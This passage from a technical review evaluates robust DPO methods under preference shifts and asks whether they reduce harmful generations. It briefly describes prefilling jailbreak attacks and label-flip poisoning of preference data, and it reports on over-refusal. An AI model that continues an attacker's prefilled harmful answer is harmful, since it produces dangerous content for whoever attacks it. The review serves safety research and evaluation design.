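The detailed scores also suggest that DPO mainly damaged the model's ability to write answers. IFEval and MATH require written answers, while the leaderboard's other four benchmarks have the model choose between given options. Of the leaderboard's 39 subtasks, KLDPO with τ = 0.01 beats DPO on all seven in mathematics, but on the other 32 it wins 15, loses 13 and ties 4. DPO leads by 0.44 to 0.36 on MuSR, a multiple-choice test of reasoning about short stories.

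DPO therefore seems to have changed the model's writing more than its knowledge. For instance, it may have made the answers too long or put them in a format that the scoring program could not read. Reading the answers to the mathematics problems would be a quick way to check. KLDPO may have avoided the damage because, at such low temperatures, it trains almost entirely on the pairs with the smallest log-ratio gaps. It stops widening the gap on pairs that the model has already learned, so the policy may drift less. That would be useful, but a larger β or stopping training earlier might achieve the same.

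None of these benchmarks involves a shift in preferences. The answer to a mathematics problem does not depend on who asks, and in IFEval a program checks whether a response follows the instructions. Jian and Yang's comparison of four methods on Llama-3.2-1B also shows that higher scores on these benchmarks do not indicate better worst-case protection. WDPO averaged 28.0 over the six benchmarks and DPO averaged 28.3. Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to high-loss pairs, had the highest average, 28.95.

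### From a reward model's labels to people's labels

Sahu and Wells also tested transfer between datasets. They trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 responses that ArmoRM had scored, then tested them on up to 1,024 pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless (HH) dataset. The prompts, the responses and the source of the labels all change, so this shift is more realistic than a new mixing weight. The table gives the models' win rates in percent.

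| Method | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein ball | 76.1 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.2 |
| REBEL, KL ball | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| REBEL, chi-squared ball | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

A "win" here means that a test pair has a positive log-ratio gap, so the figure is a form of preference accuracy. Nobody compared the models' own responses, and a model could rank HH pairs well and still write poor answers.

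WDPO and KLDPO lead DPO by 1.3 to 2.5 points. If the ± figures are independent standard errors, each of these differences has a standard error of about 2 points. The ± figures are about as large as expected from testing on 1,000 pairs, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs. All the methods were tested on the same pairs, so a pair-by-pair comparison would be more precise. The chi-squared version of REBEL leads DPO more clearly, by about 5 points, but it was also trained on numerical reward differences, which DPO did not use.

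This may not have been a transfer test. According to the main text, Sahu and Wells deliberately did no training on HH. In the appendix, however, they describe holding out a small test set from HH and training on the rest, then a few lines later refer to training on other sources. The scores are also surprisingly high, given that plain DPO reached only 63.6% accuracy when Wu and colleagues trained the larger Pythia-2.8B on HH itself. Llama is a newer and better model, so this doesn't prove that HH pairs entered the training data, but the code should settle the question.

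### Four shifts in one benchmark

Jian and Yang built the most systematic test. Like the first experiment, it uses emotional posts and a mixture of anger and fear. For each prompt, the model wrote eight completions, and those with the highest and lowest reward at α₀ = 0.2 formed the training pair. They then measured preference accuracy under four changes:

- **Groups.** Six clusters of examples, very unequal in size during training, have equal shares in the test.
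- **Prompts.** A synonym replaces at most one word in each prompt, from a list of six: "feel", "happy", "sad", "angry", "afraid" and "love".
- **Preferences.** The mixing weight moves from 0.2 to 0.8, so anger counts for more than fear.
- **Combined.** All three changes happen together.

Under the combined shift, WDPO was more accurate than DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B (84.2% against 82.6%) but less accurate on Llama-3.2-1B (86.7% against 87.4%), averaged over three training runs. The difference is about three standard errors for Qwen and less than one for Llama. With so few runs, the Qwen result is only suggestive, and the Llama result could easily be noise.

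Accuracy without a shift helps explain the disagreement. Before the shift, WDPO scores 2.0 points below DPO on Qwen and 1.2 below it on Llama. The combined shift lowers WDPO's accuracy by less than a point on either model. It lowers DPO's by 4.3 points on Qwen, enough for WDPO's robustness to make up for its lower initial accuracy, but by only 1.3 on Llama, which is not enough.

To separate protection against a shift from general improvement, we can compare a method's gains over DPO with and without the shift. The next table compares these gains for WDPO and the three-level method, in points of average accuracy.

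| Model and method | Gain without a shift | Average gain under the four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, WDPO | −2.0 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, three-level | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, three-level | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, three-level | +1.1 | +4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, three-level | +5.3 | +5.2 |

The three-level method helps the Qwen models mainly when the data shift, as a robust method should, but it helps the Llama models at least as much when there is no shift. The largest gain in the table, on Llama-3.2-3B, therefore has little to do with robustness.

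Unequal tuning could explain part of the three-level method's advantage over plain DPO. The three-level method's search grid has 640 combinations of settings, while plain DPO had almost nothing to tune because β and the learning rate were fixed. The larger models also have lower DPO accuracy than the smaller ones in the same family (78.6% against 86.9% for Qwen, without a shift), possibly because the fixed settings suited the smaller models better.

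The shifts are mild. Moving most of the weight from fear to anger lowers DPO's accuracy by only 3.9 points on Qwen-0.5B and 1.8 on Llama-1B. If the new criterion reversed most judgements, a model that had learned the old one would score below 50%. On Llama-3.2-3B, replacing words in the prompts even raised DPO's accuracy by a point.

### Does the ball contain the simulated shift?

A simulated shift outside the ambiguity set can still be a useful test, but a good result then cannot confirm that the guarantee works.

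A strength of the anger and fear test of Xu and colleagues is that its whole preference shift fits inside a KL ball of moderate size. In the most extreme pair possible, one response scores 1 for fear and 0 for anger, and the other scores the reverse. Annotators would prefer the fearful response 69% of the time at α = 0.1 and 27% of the time at α = 1. The KL divergence between these two label distributions is 0.37, and it is smaller for every other pair. With the same prompts and responses, the whole shift therefore lies within 0.37 of the training population. Without a record of KLDPO's implied radius, we can't tell whether it trained against a ball that large.

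The preference shift that Jian and Yang test is different because a fixed rule determines the labels. If the new weight reverses the ranking of a pair, the label always flips, whereas their label set allows a flip with a probability of at most 20%, so the shift falls outside the set. Their test of group proportions also falls outside the set, as noted earlier, so the gains under either shift cannot be explained by the set containing the shifted distribution.

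Another weakness of the emotion and ArmoRM tests is that the reward model that labelled the training pairs also scores the results. The emotion classifier of Xu and colleagues was 84% accurate, so it must sometimes misclassify harmless phrases as fearful. A policy that learns to produce those phrases gets a high score, and changing α does not correct these errors. Having people, or at least a separately trained model, judge the results would avoid this problem.

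### A better test

Real preference data now make a stronger test possible. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India. Some prompts were the same for many annotators, so a researcher can compare how different countries judge the same responses. Annotators wrote the other prompts themselves, which also brings in differences in what people ask. A test could proceed as follows:

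1. Train on four countries and hold out the fifth, then rotate. Also hold out some annotators from the four training countries. Accuracy on these people is the baseline without a country shift, and a robust method should narrow the gap between it and accuracy in the new country.
2. Tune DPO as carefully as the robust method, with the same number of trial runs. Vary β, the learning rate and the length of training, and include the reference policy in the results.
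3. Fix the radius before looking at the test country. A researcher could choose it on a shift to India, for example, and test it on a shift to Brazil.
4. Repeat the training with different random seeds. If accuracy varies by one point between runs, detecting a one-point difference with 80% probability takes about 16 runs per method. Three or four runs can detect only differences of two points or more.
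5. Compute the uncertainty by resampling annotators instead of comparisons, because one person's judgements resemble each other. With about 65 comparisons per person and a correlation of only 0.05 between them, 10,000 comparisons carry as much information as about 2,400 independent ones.
6. Report the average and every group's result. The lowest score alone is misleading. If five countries all have a true accuracy of 80% and supply 200 test pairs each, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 77% on average.
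7. Have people from the held-out country compare newly written responses as well, since ranking pairs correctly does not guarantee good writing.

The candidate responses matter too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found in experiments that no preference-learning method could steer a model effectively towards a given value when the candidates differed only through random sampling from a model. The simulated tests above built their training pairs this way. If two responses hardly differ in the values they express, the label gives little information about what the annotator cares about, and no reweighting can add it.

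Testing on a second dataset can show whether the result depends on how one team collected its data. *PLURAL* (2026) provides about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil, which could be used to test a model trained on Community Alignment. The older PRISM dataset has detailed profiles of participants from many countries, but according to *PLURAL*, it leans heavily towards Western countries and has too few examples per country to train country-specific models. It may still be useful for testing on held-out annotators.

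Surveys cover many more countries. The version of GlobalOpinionQA in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has 2,088 multiple-choice questions and 28,763 question-country pairs, each with the distribution of people's answers. This averages about 14 countries per question, enough to hold out several at once. The answers record opinions rather than judgements of a model's responses, so a good result would not show that people in those countries like what the model writes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists WorldValuesBench as having richer demographic detail, which would allow tests on age groups or levels of education.

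Testing a change over time requires dated labels. The World Values Survey, one of the sources of GlobalOpinionQA, repeats many questions years apart, so a researcher could train on an earlier round and test on a later one. For judgements of model responses, the simplest approach is to have a new sample of people relabel old pairs a year or two later.

Ramesh and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment, on survey answers from five countries, but every test country was also in the training data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) compares WDPO and KLDPO with other methods, but it uses deliberately flipped labels instead of a new population. Running DPO, KLDPO and WDPO on Community Alignment with one country held out would need no new data and would test the claim about regional differences that motivated the two robust methods.

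## Whether robust training reduces harmful generations

Robust DPO lowers a loss on recorded pairs of responses, but harm depends on what the model writes. The argument that this reduces harmful generations runs as follows. Deployment brings dangerous requests that are rare in the training data, and the ambiguity set contains this shift. The pairs with the highest losses are those where the model favours a harmful response. Training raises the margins on these pairs, which makes harmful responses less likely, including ones that appear in no pair.

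Each step of the argument can fail, and the evidence for the argument as a whole is indirect because no published test of KLDPO, WDPO, Dr. DPO, group-robust DPO or DPO-PRO seems to count harmful outputs on safety prompts.

### Are the dangerous requests in the ball?

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) applied ordinary DPO to safety data and tested the result on three collections of harmful requests from other sources. The rarer harm categories, each under 5% of the training prompts, together made up 14% of those prompts but 39% of the test requests. If nothing else had changed, a KL radius of about 0.19 could cover this shift.

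But the prompts also differed. Given a random test prompt and a random training prompt, a classifier could tell which was which at least 96% of the time. New prompts lie outside every KL ball around the training pairs, and they lie inside a Wasserstein ball only if they are close enough to the training pairs under the ground metric.

Attackers make harmful generations harder to prevent because they look for cases the preference data doesn't cover. In a prefilling attack, for example, the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and has the model continue. This attack succeeded 60% of the time against the Qwen3-8B model that Kumar and colleagues trained with ordinary DPO.

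### Are the high-loss pairs the harmful ones?

Whether robust training reduces harmful generations depends on what the preference labels measure. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify the responses in two popular safety datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because the label marks only which of two responses is safer. In the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH dataset, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because annotators often rejected a response for being unhelpful.

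A high loss on a pair of harmful responses means that the model favours the worse one. KLDPO would give this pair extra weight and so raise the odds of the other response, which is also harmful. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports that one ordinary DPO run gave safe responses 55.4% of the time, while a run that left out pairs with two unsafe responses reached 80.8%. The paper also lists further supervised training as a remedy, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

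Some methods directly target the most harmful outputs. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) scores generated text for toxicity or negativity and minimizes the average score over the worst share of outputs. If 1% of outputs have a toxicity of 1 and the rest have 0, the overall average is 0.01, but the average over the worst 5% is 0.2. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach as useful against rare, severe toxicity that an average reward may overlook. Robust DPO instead emphasizes the recorded preference pairs with the highest losses, which may have little to do with toxicity.

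### A larger margin can come with more harm

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a dangerous request, and the dataset compares only two of them.

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (preferred) | 60% | 30% |
| Harmful answer (rejected) | 30% | 1% |
| Another harmful answer, not in the data | 10% | 69% |

The log-ratio gap is log(0.30/0.60) − log(0.01/0.30) ≈ 2.7. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.27, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.57 even though the total probability of a harmful answer rises from 40% to 70%. If every pair in the dataset changed this way, the worst-case loss over a KL ball of any size would also fall to 0.57.

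Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the probability of preferred responses during direct preference optimization. The displacement can be harmless if the lost probability goes to another response with the same meaning, but they call it catastrophic if the probability goes to a response with a different or opposite meaning.

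The first experiment used a single prompt and one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

This happens because of how a language model scores words. Each word has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's hidden state, which represents the text so far. Training separates the two answers by moving the hidden state along the difference between their vectors. Suppose the vectors are (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.5, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". Then "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −1). Moving the hidden state by twice this difference changes the scores by −1 for "No", −3.5 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If the probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, they become 44%, 2% and 54%. The negative meaning that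 "No" and "Never" share cancels in the difference.

### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to try to raise the refusal rates of two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled refusals as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

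For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs resembled "No" against "Never". To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the model's hidden states. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states over the preferred response and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses in a pair more similarly, and higher scores predicted larger falls in the preferred response's probability. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

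Robust weights don't remove the cause of likelihood displacement. KLDPO multiplies a pair's gradient by a positive number, which changes how strongly training pushes the two responses apart but not the direction. The theory of Razin and colleagues also covers REBEL, the basis of the robust method by Sahu and Wells. A label-robust loss eventually stops widening the gap between the responses, but at ρ = 0.05 and β = 0.1 the target gap is 29 nats, which still allows a lot of displacement.

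KLDPO could increase harmful generations. If the model has trouble separating two similar refusals, their margin stays near zero while other margins grow, so KLDPO gives the pair more weight, whereas Dr. DPO would give it less. Nobody seems to have tested this, but comparing KLDPO's weights with the pairs' similarity scores would be an easy first check.

### Displacement does not always lead to harm

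Later results are more mixed. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight base models on PKU-SafeRLHF. They tracked likelihoods on Gemma-2, where DPO made the preferred responses much less likely. But averaged over all eight models, DPO had one of the lowest attack success rates (the share of malicious prompts that produce unsafe output). It also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. The probability lost from preferred responses therefore seems to have shifted mostly to refusals, or at least to something other than harmful text.

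At β = 0.01, DPO's answers on Llama-3.1 became so poor that Cherednichenko and Klypa consider its attack success rate uninformative about safety. Xu and colleagues used the same β for all the Llama runs in their experiments with KLDPO and WDPO, which is another reason to suspect that their DPO baseline was weak.

Displacement may also explain some of the decline in mathematics performance in those runs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO tends to hurt performance on mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct, so lost probability can easily go to a wrong one.

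*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) found that models trained with DPO were less resistant to prefilling attacks than models trained directly on safe responses. DPO's results were closer to those of a method that only lowers the probability of harmful responses, which suggests that DPO teaches a model what to avoid better than what to write instead.

Changing the penalty for moving away from the reference policy may help more than changing the weights on preference pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that the penalty must meet a certain condition to prevent displacement, but not that meeting it is enough. A loss built on this condition reduced displacement in experiments.

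### Harmful text that appears in no pair

Ordinary DPO can reduce harmful responses well beyond the pairs it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues started from models whose built-in safety training had been removed, and kept only pairs in which the preferred response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over the three outside test collections. Their own method, *Staged-Competence*, orders the pairs from easy to hard and updates the reference policy between stages.

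| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 92.2 | 22.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.7 | 38.1 | 13.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 73.9 | 10.3 | 2.6 |

The experiment also shows that preference accuracy is a poor predictor of harm. The Qwen3-8B models trained with the two methods ranked 86.1% and 88.8% of held-out pairs correctly, but their rates of harmful responses differed by almost 25 percentage points. A robust method that improves accuracy by a point or two could similarly have a large effect on harm or no effect.

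### What tests of robust DPO have measured

Papers on robust DPO often mention safety as a motivation. Jian and Yang argue that protecting against only one kind of shift leaves a model vulnerable to the others, which matters for safe deployment. Xu and colleagues warn of catastrophic failures when preferences change, but neither paper's experiments measure safety.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing a plain KL-robust loss on safety-related data, in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*. Their method, DoRA, aims to keep outliers from dominating the KL-robust weights. Before applying those weights, it multiplies each loss by a classifier's estimate of how closely the responses resemble human-preferred ones. They trained Mistral-7B on HH prompts with four responses each, and had GPT-4o compare the model's answers with the dataset's preferred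 ones. A ranking version of DPO won 75.0% of comparisons on its own, 76.0% with plain KL weights and 78.0% with DoRA. For another ranking method, LIRE, plain KL weights lowered the win rate from 72.8% to 65.0%. With the usual two responses per prompt, Dr. DPO won 75.2% and DPO 74.8%, a difference well within the reported error.

| Work | Safety-related data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No | Reward scores and capability benchmarks |
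| Wu and colleagues | HH | Preference accuracy and GPT-4 win rates |
| Sahu and Wells | HH | Rewards and the sign of the log-ratio gap |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | HH | GPT-4o win rates |
| Jian and Yang | No | Preference accuracy and capability benchmarks |
| Ramesh and colleagues | No | Loss and accuracy for each group |
| *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* | No | Reward scores and win rates |

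Mandal and colleagues also tested on pairs about harmlessness, but counted how many the model ranked correctly.

Sahu and Wells report an HH "win rate" that counts positive log-ratio gaps on recorded pairs, so there are no generated outputs to check for harm. In the example with three answers, the pair would count as a win even though harmful answers became much more common. Because most rejected responses in the single-turn HH data are safe, a positive gap often means only that the model has moved towards the more helpful of two safe answers.

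GPT-4 comparisons at least use generated text, but a model can win them by giving longer or more helpful answers to harmless questions. Its win rate would hardly change if its share of harmful responses rose from 1% to 2%.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* addresses an attacker who flips labels to steer a model towards an outcome that might be toxic. Its theorems bound how far the trained policy can move from the policy that clean labels would produce, so they don't help if ordinary DPO on clean labels already makes the model less safe. Its main defence removes the pairs whose responses differ most, because flipping those labels does the most damage. But experiments by Razin and colleagues suggest that pairs with clearly different responses are best for teaching refusals, so removing them could increase displacement.

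*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to measuring rare harm. It trains models with risk-sensitive games, a related approach but not a robust version of DPO, and divides the average score of the worst quarter of results by the overall average. A ratio near 1 means consistent performance. Across 17 harm categories with high-severity prompts, supervised models had ratios between 0.10 and 0.32, and risk-adjusted methods reached 0.64 or more in most categories. The ratio does not measure how many outputs were harmful.

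### The best case for a benefit

Robust DPO has the best chance of reducing harm when the dangerous requests in the data are correctly labelled but too few to outweigh the ordinary ones. Suppose 99% of pairs are ordinary requests for which annotators preferred a detailed answer, and 1% are dangerous requests for which they preferred a refusal. The model has one parameter, a, for detail in general and another, b, for refusing dangerous requests. The margin is a on ordinary pairs and b − a on dangerous ones.

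After ten gradient steps of size 1 from zero, standard DPO has a margin of 2.20 on ordinary pairs and −2.13 on dangerous ones. The model has learned to give detailed answers to both. If the dangerous pairs get half of the total weight, the margins are 0.55 and 1.16. The model then ranks both kinds of pair correctly, though with a smaller margin on the ordinary ones than before.

Kumar and colleagues give some reason to expect such a problem in practice. With ordinary DPO, the harmful response rate was 29.7% in the rare harm categories and 16.5% in the common ones. The rare categories may be harder, but there is room for improvement.

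The benefit depends on whether the model can tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones. If the model had only the parameter a, equal weights would bring both margins to zero, and it would be no more likely to refuse than the reference policy. The preferred response must also be safe and clearly different from the rejected one, and later dangerous requests must resemble those in the data. With enough training, ordinary DPO would also learn the distinction in this example, so robust weighting matters most when training is short.

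Group-robust DPO is better suited than KLDPO to reducing harmful generations if the developer can label the dangerous requests. Ramesh and colleagues suggest helpful and harmful examples as possible groups, but their language-model experiment used countries as groups. KLDPO needs no group labels, but it can give extra weight to mislabeled pairs and to harmless pairs that are hard. Sampling dangerous requests more often might work as well as either method, so a test should compare all three.

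### A test that could settle the question

Kumar and colleagues' design is a good starting point because they trained all methods on the same cleaned data and tested them on outside prompts. A researcher could mix their safety pairs with ordinary ones so that dangerous requests make up 1% of the data, then compare the reference policy, ordinary DPO, DPO with extra sampling of dangerous requests, and the robust methods. As in the test for preference shifts, every method needs equal tuning.

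A weak baseline could account for most of the apparent gain from robust training. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) raised a DPO model's rate of safe responses from 45.2% to 82.1% by cutting both responses in each pair to the same length. Results can also vary widely between training runs. For ordinary DPO on Qwen3-8B, one of the harmful response rates in the study by Kumar and colleagues had a standard deviation of 10 points over three runs, so detecting a 10-point difference would take about 16 runs per method.

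The main test should use harmful requests from a source not used in training or tuning. A second test on held-out requests from the training source would help explain the result. If a robust method reduces harm only in the second test, its protection does not extend to new kinds of request.

An evaluation should sample full answers from each model at the temperature users will encounter, with and without attacks. If 300 independent samples contain no harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples with no harmful output, and distinguishing 1% from 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 4,700 samples per method. Repeated answers to the same prompt add less information: with ten answers to each of 300 prompts and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 545 independent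 samples.

The average success rate also doesn't show how many different harmful behaviours the model can be made to produce. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) therefore also reports the share of its 159 test behaviours that at least one attempt produces. With ten attempts at each, an average success rate of 5% could mean that the model produces 8 behaviours every time or 80 behaviours once each.

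The judge should be independent of the model that labelled the training data. Kumar and colleagues checked 200 responses and found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of them. That is good enough when a third of responses are harmful but not when 1% are, because a judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses would then produce about two false alarms for every harmful response. People should review every flagged response and a random sample of the others.

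A model that refuses everything has a very low attack success rate, as *DOG-DPO* (2026) points out. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO improved safety but lowered accuracy on a test of over-refusal from 91.84% to 80.67%. With one way of choosing the training pairs, safety reached 100% but that accuracy fell to 51.82%. The researcher should therefore run each method at several strengths and compare harmful response rates where the methods refuse harmless requests equally often. Answer quality needs a separate check, because a model that writes nonsense may neither refuse nor produce harmful content.

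The researcher should also record the probability of the preferred responses during training. If that probability falls while harmful outputs increase, displacement is a likely cause, and removing pairs with similar responses would be a better next step than increasing the radius of the ambiguity set.
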